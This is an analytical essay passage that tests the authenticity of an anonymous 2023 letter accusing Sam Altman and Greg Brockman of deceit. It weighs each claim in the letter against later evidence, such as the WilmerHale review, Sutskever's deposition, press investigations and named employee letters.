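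The agreements weaken part of the case for doubting the letter. People who could lose their savings for criticising OpenAI would have had good reason to leave out their names and any document that might be traced to them, and they might also have kept their stories vague. Employees who did go public had similar trouble. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI staff and two people from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they offered.

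But a forger would also have stayed anonymous, and fear of retaliation is a standard explanation in anonymous letters. It is also unclear whether people who left between 2018 and 2020 had signed the same terms as those who left in 2024. The writers complained at length about the silencing of dissent but did not mention any such agreement, which would have been their best example. They may have avoided the subject because the agreements were confidential. If they had described the clauses in November 2023, that would have been strong evidence of inside knowledge.

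### A test for inside knowledge

A detail in the letter supports its authenticity only if it was not public on 21 November 2023 and someone later confirmed it independently. The writers could have copied anything already public, such as Altman's quarrel with Musk, and an unconfirmed detail may merely sound like inside knowledge. Because the letter was so widely read, a former employee who repeated one of its stories in 2024 might have been remembering the letter. A personnel file from 2019 would be independent confirmation because it predates the letter.

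The match also has to be close. If a forger made seven vague, independent guesses about life at OpenAI, each with a 20% chance of resembling something that later proved true, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 1 − 0.8^7, or about 79%. Conflicting promises of compute are a fairly safe guess at any AI laboratory where several teams want the same machines. A dismissal in the right week of November 2019, for the reason the writers gave, would be much harder to guess.

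Even a detail that met both conditions would show only that the writers had access to inside information. A current employee or a friend of a former one could also have had that access. A false allegation would not prove that the letter was a forgery either, since real former employees could have misremembered events or lied about them.

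## What later evidence says about the letter's claims, December 2023 to 2026

The anonymous letter called for an independent investigation of Altman's conduct since August 2018. On 8 December 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale to conduct a narrower review of the events behind the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI published the outcome three months later, and most of what the public has since learned about Altman's conduct came from other sources.

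### The WilmerHale review

According to the summary OpenAI released, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. The document count averages about 39 for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, no more than the number of messages a busy office worker can send in a day.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the firing. It concluded that the decision had nothing to do with product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and other outsiders. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The firm concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then declared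 its full confidence in Altman and Greg Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

This result does not rule out that Altman misled his directors, because he could have done so in a way that left them free to dismiss him but not obliged to. WilmerHale also found that the old board's announcement, which charged that Altman was "not consistently candid", accurately described the directors' reasons. The summary does not include the firm's view on whether the charge was true.

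The writer Gwern Branwen, who commented on the affair at length, objected that the lawyers had looked only at the firing. That is mostly right, though according to OpenAI they also evaluated management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board and others that the lawyers found themselves, so a few older complaints may have come up. But the summary mentions neither August 2018 nor the anonymous letter.

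It's unclear whether WilmerHale heard from any former employees. The summary refers to "other pertinent witnesses", who could include some, but it doesn't mention an open call for statements or a promise of confidentiality, which were the letter's two other requests. The new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but OpenAI described it as a resource for employees and contractors, which would exclude people who had already left.

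Outsiders can't check what WilmerHale's lawyers covered, because they apparently never wrote a report. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, told The Verge he had confirmed that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings (*Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*). The public received only a press release of about 800 words. Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

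### The allegations one by one

The table compares the letter's claims with evidence that has come out since. "Untested" means that this evidence does not settle the claim, not that someone investigated it and found nothing.

| Claim in the anonymous letter | Result |
|---|---|
| Altman made conflicting promises of compute | Partly supported |
| Altman had staff secretly investigate employees, including Sutskever | Untested |
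| Altman used nonprofit resources for personal goals, partly out of a grudge against Musk | Untested |
| Altman delayed reports on secret research, and critics lost their jobs in November 2019 | Untested |
| Brockman used discriminatory language against a colleague | Untested |
| Special rules applied to Brockman | Untested |
| Lightcap promised to publish the profit-cap documents | Untested |
| Attrition was about 50% from January 2018 to July 2020 | Untested |
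| Altman showed a pattern of deceit and manipulation | Supported by several former colleagues, disputed by Altman |

None of the claims is marked as contradicted, but this does little to support them, because a claim that nobody has tested would not be marked that way either.

The letter's allegation that Altman promised the same computing resources twice has the best support. In December 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever had complained to fellow directors that autumn about the promotion of another researcher, Jakub Pachocki. He told them it fitted a long-running pattern in which Altman set employees against each other, or promised the same resources and responsibilities to two executives. People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that Altman moved computing resources between teams with little warning, though reallocating them is a normal part of running a laboratory.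 Altman has described his management style as "dynamic".

A later dispute concerned the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to this. Leike left for Anthropic that year and complained publicly that safety had "take[n] a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025).

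The pledge was easy to misunderstand, which could explain some of the disappointment. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the team was due 20 over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company's supply then doubled, those 20 units would be only 10% of the new total. The dispute is also a poor match for the letter's claims, because it concerns one unkept promise to one team, made three years after the period when the writers measured attrition. Sutskever's complaint is closer to what they described, but it too reached the directors in 2023, and The Wall Street Journal did not tie it to particular projects from the writers' time.

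The closest evidence to the letter's claim of secret investigations concerns other conduct. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes a countersurveillance audit at OpenAI, which is a search for hidden microphones and other signs of spying by outsiders. The audit could show that Altman feared being watched, but not that he had his own employees watched. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Tasha McCauley had tried to speak to executives without Altman present, and that he demanded to know about any contact between directors and staff. This suggests that Altman wanted to control what his board heard, but it falls well short of evidence that Sutskever was investigated.

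The audit would be relevant to the grudge against Musk only if Altman suspected Musk of the spying, and even then, checking an office for microphones is a normal use of an organisation's money. The idea of a simple grudge is also complicated by Altman's later behaviour. According to court files from Musk's lawsuit, in February 2023 Altman asked Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director close to Musk, whether he should praise Musk in public, and he later did. This doesn't refute the letter, because Altman could have praised Musk while resenting him, but the letter's actual charge was that Altman misused charitable resources.

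Sutskever wrote a separate document about Brockman, according to extracts from his 2025 deposition in thezvi's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*. The extracts don't describe its contents, so it can't support the allegations about discriminatory language or special rules. They do show that Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, had wanted Brockman fired and control of all research for himself. This must have happened before Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, which puts it roughly in the period the letter covers. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. Colleagues were evidently fighting over Brockman's position, but the extracts give no reason to connect that fight with the employee in the letter.

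The evidence on the letter's claims about the 2019 dismissals and the attrition rate has not changed since November 2023. Neither topic appears in OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review or in the passages of Sutskever's testimony that thezvi selected.

Lightcap's alleged promise to publish each investor's profit cap is now mostly of historical interest. *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of documented concerns about the company, describes OpenAI's plan to remove the caps. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that October, so the old caps would no longer show what investors stand to earn.

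### The general charge of deception

Later evidence supports the letter's broadest accusation, a "disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation", much more strongly than it supports the letter's examples. Helen Toner gave the first detailed public account from a director in May 2024. She said the old board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, as Hetzner reported. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

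Bret Taylor, the new board's chairman, answered that WilmerHale had found the firing was not based on concerns about safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. His reply is good evidence against the theory that the directors fired Altman over a dangerous product, but it doesn't address Toner's main complaint, that Altman had been dishonest with the board.

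Sutskever gave a more detailed account under oath in a deposition. He had written a 52-page memo to support the case for removing Altman. A lawyer read out its claim that Altman exhibited "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another, and Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until other directors left, because a majority of the board had been too friendly with Altman.

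The deposition establishes what Sutskever believed, but not what Altman did. At least one of the memo's examples was second-hand. Sutskever said Murati had told him that Altman pitted her against Daniela Amodei, another executive, who later co-founded Anthropic. Pachocki's promotion had also upset Sutskever, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, he made his case privately to colleagues who could question him, before the anonymous letter existed.

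The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had written to Altman with concerns about how he managed people, and had told the directors about his behaviour. She and Sutskever, two of the company's most senior technical leaders, had therefore both complained about Altman before the firing, though both signed the staff letter demanding his return. Some of the examples in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so their complaints are not fully independent evidence.

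Dario Amodei, a third senior critic, worked at OpenAI in the years the writers described. According to Hao's book, as quoted by Fortune, he and another former leader described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Amodei now runs a direct competitor, but he took more than 200 pages of notes while still at OpenAI. Tech Brew lists these notes with Sutskever's memos among the sources for The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. Notes from the time are harder to dismiss as a rival's later invention, though they may reflect a rivalry inside OpenAI.

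Farrow and Marantz spoke to well over 100 people for that investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow told The Verge that a significant majority of the people they interviewed considered Altman's honesty a concern. Some were investors who had backed him, including people who said they had played a key part in bringing him back in 2023. One prominent investor had given him the benefit of the doubt then but later concluded that he had not changed enough.

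Farrow also reports a more recent complaint that resembles the one about compute. On the day OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft's exclusive rights to certain underlying models, it also announced a deal with Amazon for AI agents with memory. People at Microsoft told him that OpenAI could not deliver the Amazon deal without encroaching on Microsoft's exclusive rights. This is one side's reading of a commercial contract and is not evidence of how Altman treated researchers in 2019, but the people making the complaint have no connection to those researchers.

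Altman has partly conceded this. According to Farrow, he attributed the problem to wanting to please people and avoid conflict, said it had hurt him most earlier in his career, and maintained that he had at least partly moved past it. In a written response to the article, quoted by AIChief, he counted "being conflict-averse" among his mistakes and said it had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He also said he was not proud of how he had handled the conflict with the old board. Someone who avoids conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear, which can look much like the incongruent promises described in the letter. The dispute is then about whether Altman knew he was misleading them.

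Altman also has defenders inside the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote after the deposition became public that the record would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone" and "more virtuous than most". Achiam worked for Altman, but had recently shown some independence by publicly criticising some of OpenAI's legal tactics. Thezvi, who quoted him, disagreed. He thought Altman had a severe problem with lying, even by the standards of his peers, but would still not swap him for a generic replacement.

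The verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not decide whether Altman was honest with his directors or employees. Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaking the agreement on which they had founded the organisation, and several of the people involved in the firing testified at the trial. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, barred his case, so Altman and OpenAI won.

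Nearly all of this evidence is about Altman. The writers also accused Brockman of the same pattern of deceit, but there is little evidence on that accusation beyond a document whose contents are missing from the published extracts.

### Whether support for the claims identifies the writers

A new report about Altman does not necessarily confirm the anonymous letter. Gwern Branwen came close to treating one as confirmation when he quoted The Wall Street Journal's passage on computing resources and added a bracketed note telling readers to compare it with The Atlantic, The Washington Post and the anonymous letter. Listed together, the sources can look like four separate accounts of the same behaviour.

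These accounts may come from fewer witnesses than they appear to. The Atlantic's article came out before the letter and is on the letter's reading list, so the letter's writers could have borrowed from it. The newspapers published their reports after the letter had spread, and relied partly on unnamed people who could have read it or even helped to write it. If one former manager helped to write the letter and then spoke to two newspapers, a reader would see three accounts from a single witness.

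Sutskever's complaint is the exception, because he made it to fellow directors in early autumn 2023 and so cannot have taken it from a letter dated 21 November. It independently supports the claim that Altman made conflicting promises, but it does little to show who wrote the letter, because a forger could have guessed it.

The effect is small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader initially thinks former employees and a forger are equally likely to have written the letter. Suppose also that former employees had a 50% chance of including a compute complaint that later proved accurate, and a forger had a 25% chance. Learning that the complaint was accurate should then raise the probability that former employees wrote the letter from 50% to 67%. If a forger was just as likely to include it, the probability should stay at 50%.

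The letter's claim of "internal distrust and infighting" is the one that so far best matches evidence that was then private. Sutskever's memo claimed that Altman pitted executives against one another. But Irving had publicly called Altman manipulative the day before the letter, and infighting is easy to allege about a company whose board has just fired its chief executive.

### Later letters with names on them

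Former employees have since spoken publicly in an open letter of June 2024 on the right to warn the public about AI risks. It followed the disclosure of OpenAI's exit agreements, as Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reported. Several signatories withheld their names, but others gave theirs, so a reporter could ask a named signatory whether the anonymous ones were real. The open letter was mostly about oversight and whistleblower protection across the industry, and it neither repeated nor tested the accusations against Altman and Brockman.

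The court brief of April 2025 was closer to the letter in subject. Twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit because they thought OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit commitments, a worry the anonymous writers shared. All twelve gave their names, and most had worked on AI safety or policy, according to Goldman (2025). In an added declaration, Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the exit agreements. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. The anonymous writers may have faced similar risks, but nobody can check whether they held any equity.

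Unlike the anonymous letter's accusations, Markov's was also narrow enough to test against company documents. His declaration supports the letter's general charge of dishonesty but none of its specific examples.

In October 2026 three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way the company had handled their firing was making former colleagues afraid to speak, and they denied leaking to the press. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company replied that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and denied punishing them for speaking out about safety. Outsiders may not know whom to believe, but emails and witnesses could disprove either account. The researchers'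 complaint of a climate of fear echoes the one in the anonymous letter, but it describes the company in 2026, under different rules and with a largely different staff, so it cannot show what happened to people who left before August 2020.
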